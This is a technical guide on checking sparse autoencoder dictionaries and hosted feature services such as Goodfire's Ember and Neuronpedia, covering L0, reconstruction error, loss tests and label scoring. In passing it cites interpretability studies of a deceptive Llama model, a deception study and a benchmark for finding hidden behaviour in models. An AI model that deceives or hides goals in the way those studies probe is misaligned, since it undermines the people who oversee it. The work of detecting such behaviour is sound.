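Test vectors work best in two stages. The user first encodes the published activations, which tests only the dictionary and the code that runs it. In fp32, the feature values should match the published ones to several digits. The user then sends the published text to the provider and compares the resulting token IDs, activations and feature values with the published ones. If only this second stage fails, the problem is in the model run or the delivery. Small differences are normal in the second stage, since a different batch size alone can change bf16 activations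 by about 1%.

If the publisher supplies no test vectors, a user of an open-weight model can make some from a reference run, but only the provider can make them for a closed model.

### How closely L0 should match

Delisle and Tan measured L0 for 24 Gemma Scope dictionaries on Wikipedia text, leaving out start, end and padding tokens. The results ranged from 2.5% below the L0 in the dictionary's label to 18% above it. Every gap larger than 5% came from the earliest layer they tested in each model. A 20% tolerance therefore allows for a change of text. The L0 of 105 in the Hugging Face thread is 54% above the stated 68, so it fails.

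Delisle and Tan's results for Llama Scope are harder to interpret. They measured an L0 of 29 to 35 on six of the dictionaries, using texts of up to 128 tokens and applying the released weights directly. He and colleagues had reported an L0 of about 50. The short texts might explain the gap, and so might a missing normalization constant, which would have made the inputs too small. Running one dictionary on longer texts, with and without the constant, would help separate these explanations.

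For a TopK dictionary, L0 is nearly always K, so the user has to rely on the other checks.

### Reconstruction error on ordinary tokens

Checking the average norm of the activations before computing the FVU can show whether they have already been normalized. Neuronpedia lists an average norm of 149 for the example dictionary, whereas normalized activations would average about 1 or 48 (the square root of 2,304).

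The page also gives an explained variance of 0.75, or an FVU of 0.25. Delisle and Tan measured an FVU of 0.21 and a nearly identical L0 for what appears to be the same dictionary. A gap of this size can come from the choice of text or the exact definition of explained variance, so it isn't evidence of a fault.

The length of the test texts matters too. In Gemma 2 9B, Google DeepMind found that the reconstruction error was close to zero at the start of a text, rose rapidly over the first few tokens and then leveled off, so a test on very short sentences would make the dictionary look too good. Quality also varies with subject and language. Among the kinds of text Google DeepMind compared, its dictionaries disturbed the model's predictions least on mathematics problems and most on a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. Google DeepMind suspects the multilingual result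 was poor because the training data was mostly English.

If the provider returns activations from several layers, the user can run the dictionary on each. The FVU should be lowest at the layer the dictionary was made for.

### When one direction holds most of the variance

A good FVU can hide a large error when massive activations put most of the variance along one direction, called the first principal component.

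Let v₁ be a vector of length 1 in that direction, and let w₁ be its share of the variance. The reconstruction error has one part along v₁ and another perpendicular to it. The squared lengths of these parts add up, so

FVU_total = w₁ FVU_along + (1 − w₁) FVU_content

FVU_along compares the error along v₁ with the variance along v₁. FVU_content does the same for everything else, which Delisle and Tan call the content. If the dictionary reconstructs the dominant direction almost perfectly, FVU_along is close to zero and

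FVU_content ≈ FVU_total / (1 − w₁)

The factor 1/(1 − w₁) is therefore how much the usual figure understates the error in the content. For the dictionaries Delisle and Tan trained, this approximation was accurate to within 0.2%. Here are five of the nine models in that comparison:

| Model | w₁ | Total FVU | Content FVU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.888% | 0.00037 | 0.330 | 891.5 |
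| GPT-2 | 96.850% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 31.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.738% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 30.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.575% | 0.047 | 0.208 | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.286% | 0.067 | 0.217 | 3.3 |

By total FVU, the Qwen dictionaries look by far the best of the five, but their content FVU is the worst.

### Computing the corrected figure

A user who has the activations and the dictionary's weights can compute the content FVU directly:

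1. Collect activations from many texts and remove the positions that the publisher excluded. Delisle and Tan used 50,000 activations to find the dominant direction.
2. Subtract the mean activation, then find v₁ with a standard principal component analysis.
3. Encode and decode a separate set of activations and compute the error e = x − x̂ for each.
4. Remove the part along v₁ from each error, which leaves e − (v₁ · e)v₁. Do the same to each activation after subtracting the mean.
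5. Add up the squared lengths of the remaining errors and divide by the sum for the remaining activations.

For example, suppose the variance is 100, of which 96 lies along v₁. If the mean squared error is 0.1 along v₁ and 1 across all other directions combined, the total FVU is 1.1/100 = 1.1%, while the content FVU is 1/4 = 25%. The shortcut gives 0.011/0.04 = 27.5%, which is slightly too high because the error along v₁ isn't zero.

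The shortcut is useful for correcting a published FVU because it needs only w₁. The user should measure w₁ on the same kinds of positions and text lengths that the publisher used. If w₁ is only a few percent, no correction is necessary.

Delisle and Tan also measured the ratio of content FVU to total FVU for released dictionaries:

| Release | Median ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | 1.02 | 1.02–1.06 |
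| OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Gemma Scope | 1.05 | 1.04–1.56 |
| Gemma Scope 2, for Gemma 3 1B | 2.1 | 1.35–2.20 |
| Qwen-Scope, all activations | 98.8 | 4.0–220 |
| Qwen-Scope, without extreme norms | 1.03 | 1.03–1.09 |

Gemma Scope's median ratio was low, but the ratio was higher in the middle layers, about 1.25 at layer 12 of the 2B model and 1.56 at layer 21 of the 9B model. For Gemma Scope 2, the ratio was above 2 at two of the three layers tested, even though the start, end and padding tokens had been left out. Users of these dictionaries should compute the content FVU, because removing the BOS token may not be enough.

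OpenAI's low ratio depends on its per-token normalization. For the same dictionary, the ratio is 1.03 for errors in the normalized vectors but 10.9 for errors in raw units.

The shortcut fails when a dictionary reconstructs the dominant direction badly. In the unfiltered Qwen-Scope case described earlier, the total FVU at layer 7 was 1.02 and w₁ was 99.71%, so the shortcut gives a content FVU of about 352. The measured value was 178, because roughly half of the error lay along the dominant direction. Without the extreme activations, the content FVU was 0.25.

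Content FVU is also easier to compare across text lengths. For a released Pythia-160M dictionary, total FVU rose from 0.024 on 128-token texts to 0.119 on 2,049-token texts, while content FVU fell only from 0.194 to 0.178. Total FVU rises because longer texts have more ordinary tokens for each massive activation at the start, which shrinks the dominant direction's share of the variance.

### Firing rates and simple features

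A feature's firing rate is the share of tokens on which it is non-zero. The rates of all features add up to L0, so two runs can have the same L0 while different features are active. Comparing the rates feature by feature can reveal this. The comparison also works for TopK dictionaries and can expose a labels file whose feature numbers belong to another dictionary.

Checking rare features requires a large sample. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 has about a 45% chance of not appearing in 8,000 independent tokens. In 100,000 tokens, it should fire about 10 times. Google DeepMind used 20,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens for its histograms, or about 20 million tokens. A user who compares only common features can use fewer.

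A few features that fire very often aren't necessarily a problem, since Google DeepMind found a cluster of them in its own dictionaries. It also found that features in wider dictionaries tend to fire less often, so the user has to compare firing rates with those published for the same dictionary. If the provider publishes only a histogram of firing rates, as Neuronpedia does on its overview page for the example dictionary, the user can compare the overall distribution but can't detect mismatched feature numbers.

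For the last check, the user picks a few features with obvious triggers, such as a particular word or a language, and writes texts with and without each trigger. Such features should be easy to find, because *Tokenized SAEs* reports that many features in RES-JB, a released set of GPT-2 dictionaries, mostly correspond to simple statistics of the input.

Checking whether a feature for a particular word responds to that word may not reveal that the activations come from the wrong layer, because the residual stream can carry information about the current word through many layers. The check is better at finding alignment errors. If a feature for "Paris" always has its highest value on the word after "Paris", the vectors and tokens are probably one position apart.

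### Which check finds which fault

In this table, "measured" means that an experiment or documented run showed the effect, and "reasoned" means that the effect follows from how the dictionary works.

| Fault | Checks that can show it | Checks that can miss it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong layer, one block off | test vectors; FVU compared across layers | shapes; L0; simple features | reasoned |
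| Normalization constant missing | average norm; FVU; L0 with ReLU or JumpReLU | L0 with TopK; simple features | reasoned |
| Constant applied twice | average norm; FVU; L0 with JumpReLU | shapes; often L0 with TopK | reasoned |
| No BOS token | token IDs; the dominant direction's share of the variance | shapes; simple features | measured for the variance share, otherwise reasoned |
| Vectors one token off | test vectors; simple features | L0; FVU; firing rates | measured for the drop in correlation with a reference, otherwise reasoned |
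| Wrong version: chat model instead of base | L0 | shapes; L0 with TopK | measured for L0 in one run, otherwise reasoned |
| Wrong version: pruned model | prediction loss; FVU compared with the original model's | L0; FVU judged without a reference | measured |
| Low precision | test vectors; frozen-dictionary test | shapes; L0 and FVU if the errors are small | measured for the frozen-dictionary test, otherwise reasoned |

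L0, FVU and firing rates can't reveal a one-token shift between the vectors and their tokens because they depend only on the vectors.

The pruning results come from *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026). Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero so that it needs fewer resources to run. The paper applied official Google DeepMind dictionaries, made for the original models, to pruned versions of those models. It used two pruning methods, magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, and Wanda, which also takes into account the size of the inputs each weight multiplies.

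| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity | FVU | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | none | 64 | 0.011 | 11.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50%, Wanda | 34,020 | 0.024 | 11.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50%, magnitude | over 1,000,000 | 0.077 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | none | 410 | 0.267 | 89.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 50%, Wanda | 904 | 0.373 | 111.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 50%, magnitude | 303,290 | 0.533 | 57.9 |

Pruning Gemma 3 1B to 50% sparsity with Wanda left it unable to predict text, yet L0 barely changed and the FVU of 0.024 looks excellent on its own. The only warning sign is that the original model's FVU was 0.011. Borobia and colleagues conclude that existing dictionaries remain usable on models pruned with Wanda up to 50%. That is poor advice for Gemma 3 1B, because a user learns little about the working model from accurate reconstructions of a broken model's activations.

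The FVU for the unpruned Gemma 3 1B is also suspiciously low. Delisle and Tan measured 0.12 to 0.17 with 16,384-feature dictionaries one layer later, even though these had more active features. Borobia and colleagues may have included massive activations that Delisle and Tan left out.

A user can often catch a broken model by checking how well it predicts text. If the provider returns the probability the model gave each token, the user can compute the prediction loss, which is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, and the perplexity, which is e raised to that loss. Borobia and colleagues report a perplexity of 410 for unpruned Gemma 2 2B and suggest a context-length mismatch as the cause. Delisle and Tan report a loss of 3.11 for the same model, also on Wikipedia text, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 22. A user who sees a gap that large should check the tokenization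 before trusting any feature values, even though the L0 and FVU look normal.

### The loss test and the limit of read-only access

The strongest standard test replaces the activation x at the hook site with its reconstruction x̂, runs the remaining blocks, and compares the prediction loss with the unmodified model's. This measures whether the reconstruction preserves the information the model uses to make its predictions. Google DeepMind uses the increase in loss as its main measure of reconstruction quality and FVU as a secondary one, because FVU ignores how errors affect the model's output. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* treats explained variance as secondary for the same reason.

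For the example dictionary, Neuronpedia lists these losses:

| Run | Prediction loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.94 |
| Activations replaced with reconstructions | 3.05 |
| Activations ablated | 12.44 |

Replacing the activations with the dictionary's reconstructions raises the loss from 2.94 to 3.05, an increase of 0.11, which raises perplexity by about 12%. Ablating the activations, which means removing the information at the hook site, for example by setting them to zero, raises the loss to 12.44. Neuronpedia also reports a score of 0.99, which is the share of the loss increase from ablation that the dictionary avoids: (12.44 − 3.05)/(12.44 − 2.94).

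The score and the increase in loss can rank hook sites differently. Google DeepMind found larger increases for residual-stream dictionaries than for attention and MLP dictionaries, but *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features* found that attention dictionaries were the worst at recovering the model's performance. The difference in measures might explain the disagreement. If ablating an attention layer raises the loss by 0.05 and using its reconstruction raises it by 0.01, the score is only 0.80, even though the increase is much smaller than the example dictionary's 0.11. A user should ask for all three losses.

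A user with read-only access can compute x̂ but can't put it back into the provider's model. If the model is open-weight, the user can run the loss test on another copy, though this tests the dictionary and not the provider's setup. For a closed model, the provider has to run the test.

FVU can't replace the loss test. Delisle and Tan's Qwen-2.5-7B dictionaries had a total FVU about 180 times lower than their Gemma-2-9B dictionaries, but in the loss test the Qwen dictionary raised the loss by 0.115 and the Gemma dictionary by only 0.080. Ranking the nine models by content FVU didn't give the same order as ranking them by loss increase either.

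The two measures can also disagree about whether a base dictionary works on a chat model. For the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, Google DeepMind found that base dictionaries raised the loss only slightly more than dictionaries trained on the chat model, but their FVU was less favorable. Google DeepMind speculates that instruction tuning adds some features that matter little for predicting the next token. In *DLM-Scope*, by contrast, the transfer problem at Dream-7B's deepest layer showed up in the loss test.

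A provider that runs the test should report the text it used, the positions it replaced, and the losses with and without the dictionary. It should also include a control run that puts the original activations back unchanged. The loss in that run should equal the original model's, apart from rounding. In SAELens, the `use_error_term` setting does this by adding the reconstruction error back, so that the output equals the original activation x.

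The provider could pass the loss test but still send the user a different tensor from the one it tested. To guard against this, the provider can return the activations and feature values from the same run. The user can then encode the activations and check that the results match the returned feature values.

### Why the most important features may not recur

Researchers also use prediction loss to rank individual features by importance. They set each feature to zero in turn and rank it higher the more the loss rises. A provider might offer such a ranking to a user who can't run the test.

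Delisle and Tan found that the top of this ranking can be unreliable. They trained dictionaries on the same data from different random starting points and counted a feature as shared if another dictionary had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This table gives the share of features that met that test:

| Model | All features | 50 most important | 50 most important after filtering |
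|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6% | 5.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8% | 6.0% | 95.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2% | 39.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1% | 87.0% | 96.0% |

In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. The top 50 were less reproducible than the dictionary as a whole in seven of the ten models. They were more reproducible in the two Gemma-2 models, where the dominant direction holds less of the variance.

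This happens because a dictionary can build the dominant direction from many combinations of features. Suppose the first coordinate is the dominant direction, and two features have decoder columns (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). If both have a value of 5, they add up to (6, 0), because their second coordinates cancel. Removing the first feature leaves (3, −4), which adds a large error in the second coordinate. The feature therefore looks important, but another training run could produce (6, 0) from a different pair.

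Delisle and Tan found 38 to 106 such features in each model, and at most 2.6% of them recurred in another run. To test the explanation, they removed only the parts of the top 50 features that lay outside the dominant direction. In four models, this did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole features.

The problem also depends on the training method. In the models with the most dominant directions, it appeared with TopK, BatchTopK and a version of JumpReLU, but not with ReLU and an L1 penalty. The penalty discourages building the direction from features that partly cancel. Publishers can also remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction. For Qwen-2.5-7B, this reduced the content error by 34% and the increase in loss by 44%.

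Someone using an existing dictionary can filter the ranking instead. The user computes the cosine similarity between each feature's decoder column and v₁, and drops features whose squared similarity is 0.01 or more. The table's last column uses this filter, which removed 0.7% to 3.9% of the active features in nine models. The filter requires only the decoder weights and a sample of activations, so it works with read-only access.

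Filtering also helped when Delisle and Tan tried to change a model's choice between "is" and "are" by editing five of the top 50 features. In Pythia-1.4B, the success rate rose from 0% with the original ranking to 32% with the filtered one. In GPT-2 it rose from 0% to 9%, and in Gemma-2-2B it stayed at about 65%.

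## Working through a hosted feature service

With a hosted feature service, the user sends text and gets back feature values or labels. The provider handles the tokens, hook site, scaling and precision, so the user can't get any of these wrong but can't check them either.

Two hosted feature services have supported Llama 3.3 70B, Meta's open-weight chat model. Goodfire deprecated its service, Ember, in February 2026, but Neuronpedia still runs the same Goodfire dictionary with its own software and labels.

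### What Ember's calls did

Goodfire launched Ember in December 2024 for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Early users included Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for safety, and the Japanese internet company Rakuten. A user needed an API key and some Python code, but no GPU. Goodfire's *Accessing Features* documents the main calls:

| Call | What the user sent | What came back |
|---|---|---|
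| `search` | a description, such as "formal writing style" | features with similar labels, 10 by default |
| `contrast` | two sets of conversations | features that distinguish the sets, five for each by default |
| `rerank` | a list of features and a description | the features that best fit the description |
| `inspect` | a conversation | the active features, summarized over all tokens |
| `activations` | a conversation | a matrix with one row per token and one column per feature |
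| `lookup` | feature numbers | the features, including their labels |

In the documentation's example, a user contrasts an ordinary reply to "Hi how are you?" with a reply in pirate speech, then reranks the resulting features by how well they fit "writing style". The user could then inspect those features in a new conversation, down to single tokens, and export their values. Testing on new conversations is important because, with tens of thousands of features, some will differ between two small sets of conversations by chance, and the test would expose most of these.

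By default, the summary from `inspect` ranked features by the number of tokens on which they were active, regardless of how strongly, and this setting was easy to overlook. Suppose that in a 10-token conversation, one feature has a value of 0.1 on every token and another has a value of 8 on a single token. The default ranks the first feature higher because it is active on 10 tokens rather than one. Ranking by the mean, maximum or sum would put the second feature first.

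Exported values could also serve as inputs to a classifier. Goodfire trained a small decision tree to classify the sentiment of financial text from three features, which Goodfire labelled "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion". The tree was 75% accurate.

Ember could also steer the model by changing feature values during text generation. Goodfire's *Quickstart* shows how to make these changes depend on other features, and how to stop a reply when a feature's value exceeds a limit.

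### What Ember returned and withheld

The `activations` call was the most useful for checking the service because it returned values for all features. A user could calculate L0 from them and compare it with the figure Goodfire published.

None of the documented calls returned hidden states, reconstructions or a normalization constant, so a user couldn't compute the FVU or run the encoder independently on the service's activations.

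The calls also took chat messages instead of token IDs, so the service applied the chat template. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* notes that every chat in its data includes the model's knowledge cutoff date. A user who sent only "Hello world" could therefore get features from text they had not written.

Goodfire also removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behavior, and filtered both user inputs and model outputs, according to McGrath in *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire*. It removed about 30% of the features in the 8B dictionary (roughly 19,700 of 65,536) and 3.5% in the 70B dictionary (roughly 2,300 of 65,536).

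Those counts include dead features, which never activate, and Goodfire gives no separate figure for harmful ones. The much larger share for the 8B model could mean that more of its features were dead. Safety researchers could email Goodfire to ask for the removed features. An auditor might need them, since a removed feature can't activate on any input.

### The dictionaries Goodfire released

On January 10, 2025, Goodfire released the dictionaries behind Ember for anyone to download:

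| | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 19 of 32 | 50 of 80 |
| Coordinates per activation | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Features | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| Published L0 | 91 | 121 |

The layer numbers appear to count from zero. Goodfire's 70B file originally had `model.layers.50` in its name, which is the Hugging Face path of the 51st block. The published code for *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, the study of the deceptive Llama model described earlier, reads the output of that block, and Neuronpedia calls the site "resid-post", meaning the residual stream after the block.

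Goodfire trained both dictionaries on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of about a million real conversations with language models. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, Goodfire's description of an earlier dictionary for Llama-3-8B, reports that features trained on web text transferred less well to chat. Goodfire suspects that many features that shape a reply occur on the chat template's special tokens. Users of these dictionaries should therefore send complete, correctly formatted chats.

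That earlier dictionary used ReLU, and its encoder did not subtract the decoder bias first. Goodfire says it used broadly the same method for the 70B model. If the released dictionaries also use ReLU, measuring L0 on both raw and normalized activations and comparing the results with the published 91 or 121 can help settle the scaling question that the release announcement leaves open.

Goodfire may also have chosen these dictionaries more for steering than for analysis. In its experience, steering works better with fewer features and a lower L0, while classifying text probably benefits from more features and from earlier or later layers. A user who only wants to read activations might do better with another dictionary if one exists for the model.

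The release did not include feature labels, and Goodfire's model card, *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50*, refers readers to Ember for them. As a result, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in their study of deception, *The Secret Agenda*, used labelled features from the service for the 8B model but unlabelled features from the downloaded file for the 70B model, which they ran in a 4-bit version. Any difference between their two analyses could therefore come from the model, the quantization or the way they obtained the features.

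### What the file size shows

The 70B weights file takes up 4.3 GB, according to the file list that Goodfire published with it. The encoder and decoder matrices each hold one number per feature and coordinate, and fp32 uses 4 bytes per number:

65,536 features × 8,192 coordinates × 2 matrices × 4 bytes = 4,294,967,296 bytes ≈ 4.29 GB

The biases add about 0.3 MB. In a 16-bit format, the same dictionary would take 2.15 GB. Size alone can't rule out a 16-bit dictionary with twice as many features, but the file list also shows the storage type `torch.FloatStorage`, which is PyTorch's name for fp32. The weights are therefore stored in fp32, the precision recommended earlier for running a dictionary. The file doesn't indicate the precision of the language model that produced the training activations.

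The removed features probably still have places in the matrices, with their weights overwritten. Each feature takes up 65,536 bytes, so deleting 3.5% of them would shrink the file to about 4.14 GB, but the file is larger than that. Keeping the places would preserve the numbering of the other features.

A user can check this by looking for encoder rows or decoder columns that contain only zeros. If Goodfire zeroed a feature's encoder row and bias, the feature will never activate, so its column in the user's results will look like that of any feature the text didn't trigger. It's best to list such features before the analysis and mark their values as missing.

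### What happened to Ember

In February 2026, Goodfire added a notice to its research pages saying that it had deprecated its SAE demo interface and API. Goodfire's *Our Series B*, from the same month, describes a "model design environment" that the company uses for its own research and with customers.

Goodfire now offers a platform called Silico and invites teams that train or fine-tune models to request access (*Build AI models the way you write software*). Verdantix, a research firm, describes Silico as downloadable macOS software for individual researchers, with an enterprise version that teams can install on their own infrastructure. Silico is for working on one's own models, so it doesn't directly replace a public API with two fixed dictionaries.

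Both dictionaries were still available from Goodfire on Hugging Face in September 2026, after the service had ended. They were last updated on January 11, 2025. The account also listed two datasets, one of robot activations and one connected with the R1 model, but no feature labels.

Some labels still exist elsewhere. *AuditBench* (2026), a test of methods for finding hidden behavior in models, ran the 70B dictionary on layer-50 activations and used Goodfire's labels. Users may also have saved labels with `lookup` while Ember was running. Anyone who needs the original labels could ask researchers who worked with them.

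### Repeating a study that used Ember

If researchers recorded a study's text, feature numbers and exported values, others can run the open model and dictionary and compare the results. The study is difficult to repeat if they recorded only UUIDs, the long codes Ember also used to identify features, because these have no obvious link to the columns of the downloaded file. It is also difficult to repeat if they recorded only labels, because a new set of labels may describe the same features differently.

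Running the 70B model locally is affordable for a small project. *43 SAE features* used one rented H200 GPU with about 140 GB of memory, loaded the model with 8-bit weights, and processed 7,146 replies in 30 to 40 minutes. It described features based on the texts that activated them most, so it did not need Goodfire's labels. The 8-bit weights would add a source of error to a close comparison with Ember.

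Steering experiments are harder to repeat. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) used Ember to steer Llama 3.3 70B with features labeled, for example, "Acts of deception and dishonesty". They varied each feature's strength from −0.6 to +0.6 and measured how often the model claimed to be conscious. Suppressing the features made such claims more frequent, and strengthening them made the claims rarer.

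To repeat this with the downloaded dictionary, a researcher has to convert those strengths into feature values. In Goodfire's earlier preview for Llama-3-8B, the scale ran from minus to plus the highest value the feature had reached in the company's labelling data. Ember may have worked differently, since Goodfire said when launching it that the company had improved its steering method and would publish the details later.

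A strength of 0.5 could mean that the service sets a feature to half its highest observed value, or that it adds half that maximum to the feature's current value. If the maximum is 10 and the value on the current token is 3, the first method gives 5 and the second gives 8. Berg and colleagues describe adding a scaled version of each feature, which favors the second reading but leaves the scale unknown. A researcher could estimate the maximum from LMSYS-Chat-1M, though the highest value in a sample tends to grow with sample size.

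Small errors in this conversion can change the outcome. Goodfire strengthened a pirate-speech feature while the model answered a question about the Andromeda galaxy. At a strength of 0.4, the answer contained a few elements of pirate speech, and at about 0.5 the whole style changed. Most of the facts were still correct at 0.6, but many were wrong at 1. A replication of a steering study should therefore test a range of strengths and compare the shape of the whole curve, because a match at one strength could be a coincidence.

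### Neuronpedia's version of the service

Neuronpedia dates its own API to March 2024, nine months before Goodfire launched Ember as the first hosted API for interpretability. It began running Goodfire's 70B dictionary in November 2025, as announced in Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*. Through the API, a user can get:

- one feature's values on a chosen text
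- the most active features in a text
- the most active features on each token

At launch, one request could contain up to four texts of 256 tokens each, so checking a rare feature's firing rate on 100,000 tokens would take about 98 full requests. The lists of most active features are also less useful for checking L0 than Ember's full matrix was.

Neuronpedia has its own labels for the features. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote its label for feature 38122, "client and software", whereas Goodfire used Anthropic's Claude for the labels in its earlier preview. A search for "deception" may therefore return different features on Neuronpedia than it would have through Ember, even though the dictionary is the same. Unlike Goodfire, Neuronpedia lets users download its labels.

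The example texts come from 10,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, also from LMSYS-Chat-1M. That is 1.28 million tokens, too few to cover the rarest features. A feature that fires on one token in a million has about a 28% chance of never firing in a sample that size. Feature 44478 has no label and no known activations on Neuronpedia, so it could be rare, dead or removed. A user can look at its weights in the downloaded file to narrow down the explanation.

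Neuronpedia's main page for the Goodfire dictionary, *llama3.3-70b-it · 50-resid-post-gf*, shows "No Configuration Found" where technical details would normally appear. Neuronpedia lists the hook name, number format, architecture, context length and training dataset for a Llama Scope dictionary. For Goodfire's, it lists a file name and a layer, but not how the service scales the activations.

Neuronpedia doesn't appear to host Goodfire's 8B dictionary. It hosts dictionaries by the researcher Andy Arditi for seven layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, including layer 19, but their feature numbers and directions differ from Goodfire's. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) chose layer 19 on the grounds that Goodfire's dictionary was the only public one for that model. By then, Arditi's had been on Neuronpedia for months, so a comparison across layers was possible.

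### Changes and saved results at Neuronpedia

A hosted model's availability can change while the dictionary stays the same. On a 2025 version of Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct SAE*, visitors who wanted to run new text through the dictionary had to contact the team to request it. In 2026, Neuronpedia's *Llama3.3-70B-IT* let visitors search using their own text.

In August 2026, Neuronpedia's creator, Johnny Lin, announced interp-engine, a new program for running models that uses vLLM by default and now handles all of Neuronpedia's production work (Lin, 2026, *Introducing*). Tests comparing its outputs with those of other programs on more than 50 models found several errors in the other programs. Results from before and after the switch to interp-engine may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the text, so users should record the date of every request.

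According to Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use*, the site saves the results of text searches, steering and searches for the most active features, so that it can show them again without using a GPU. If a user repeats one of these requests and gets identical values, the site may have returned the saved copy, so the repeat may not be an independent test. The site doesn't save tests of a single feature, so these are better for measuring how much values vary between runs.

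Steering strengths are on a different scale from Ember's. By default, the service multiplies the feature's vector by the chosen strength and adds the result to the activations, according to Neuronpedia's *Steering*. The page's sample request for a Gemma feature uses a strength of 38.5 and a further multiplier of 4. Entering a strength of −0.6 from Berg and colleagues' study would therefore produce a different change, probably a much smaller one. Users can set a random seed to make the output repeatable and send up to 240 steering requests an hour.

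*Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) released the platform's code and 4 TB of data, so a user who needs more control can run a private copy.

### Local and hosted encoding compared

A provider that runs the language model and returns activations still receives the text, so running the sparse autoencoder locally doesn't by itself keep the text private.

| | Model and dictionary run locally | Provider returns activations, user runs the dictionary | Provider runs both |
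|---|---|---|---|
| What the user can check | every step from tokens to feature values | scaling, encoding and reconstruction error, but not the model run | responses to chosen texts, and L0 if the service returns all values |
| What the user can repeat later | everything, if the user keeps the files and software versions | the encoding, from saved activations | nothing new once the service closes |
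| Who receives the text | only the user | the provider | the provider, which may also save the results |

For an open-weight model, a user can check a hosted service before sending it a large dataset by running a few texts locally, encoding the activations with the downloaded dictionary, and comparing the results with the hosted values. If all the hosted values differ from the local ones by the same factor, the service probably reports them in different units. If the values match after a shift of one token, the positions are misaligned. If most of the active features are different, the service may be using another layer, chat template or normalization constant.

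## Checking feature labels before relying on them

Users of a hosted service often find features by searching their labels, so a misleading label can lead them to pick the wrong feature before they look at any of its values. They can check a label with only the feature's values on some well-chosen texts.

### How a label is written and scored

A language model, the explainer, reads short texts on which a feature fires and describes what they have in common. A second model, the scorer, then uses that description to predict where the feature fires in other texts. Three versions of this test are common:

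- In detection, the scorer decides whether the feature fires anywhere in a text.
- In fuzzing, the scorer sees a text with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens fit the label.
- In simulation, the scorer predicts the feature's value on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

An explainer shown only the examples where a feature is strongest can write too narrow a label. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports significantly better scores when the examples came from the whole range of feature values, so it's worth asking the provider how it chose its examples.

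### What a good score leaves out

A label can score highly on a detection test even if the feature misses most cases of what the label describes. Suppose 1,000 of a million texts contain deception, and a feature labelled "deception" fires on 200 of those texts and no others. A detection test might use 50 texts on which the feature fires and 50 random texts on which it doesn't. All of the first 50 contain deception, and probably none of the second 50 do, because deception appears in only 800 of the 999,800 texts on which the feature doesn't fire. The label therefore gets a near-perfect score, even though the feature misses 80% of the deceptive texts.

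Labels can miss narrow exceptions. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to check the labels of a Gemma 2 9B dictionary. One expert found a feature that fires on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which has its own feature. Each label looked right by itself, and the expert noticed the exception only by reading the two features' examples side by side. Such arbitrary splits seem to be rare, at 18 to 57 of the 16,384 features, depending on the expert. A user can look for them by comparing a feature with others whose decoder columns point in similar directions.

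A test that uses only examples with strong feature values also doesn't check the label at weak values, where labels tend to fit worst. None of these tests changes the model's activations, so they can't show whether the feature affects the model's behavior. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, the best single feature distinguished known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but steering with a single feature had no effect on how well the model's refusals matched its knowledge.

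### How far to trust label scores

Some tests are easy to pass without reading the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 GPT-2 features. By Chen's reconstruction, texts on which the feature fired had an average of 1.9 marked tokens, and texts on which it did not fire had 3.6. A rule Chen wrote, which only counts marked tokens, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of text) of 0.969 when given the number of marks in the texts on which the feature did not fire. Language models that had read the labels reached 0.838. On 500 new features, a version of the rule that was not given the number of marks in those texts scored 0.902, and the language models scored 0.844.

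The two language models tested as scorers probably weren't counting marks, since Chen found no sign of it in either. The labels also carry information, since one scorer's predictions on ordinary text correlated with the actual values at 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. But a fuzzing score of 0.84 doesn't by itself show that a label is good. Users can run a similar control by scoring a feature with another feature's label. If the wrong label scores nearly as well, the test isn't measuring how well the label fits the feature.

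Scores for individual features are also unstable. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same features repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features. A value of 1 means all of it, and values around 0 mean none. In each cell, the first number is for Pythia-160M and the second for Apertus-8B:

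| What changed | Detection | Fuzzing | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of example texts | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.02, −0.05 |
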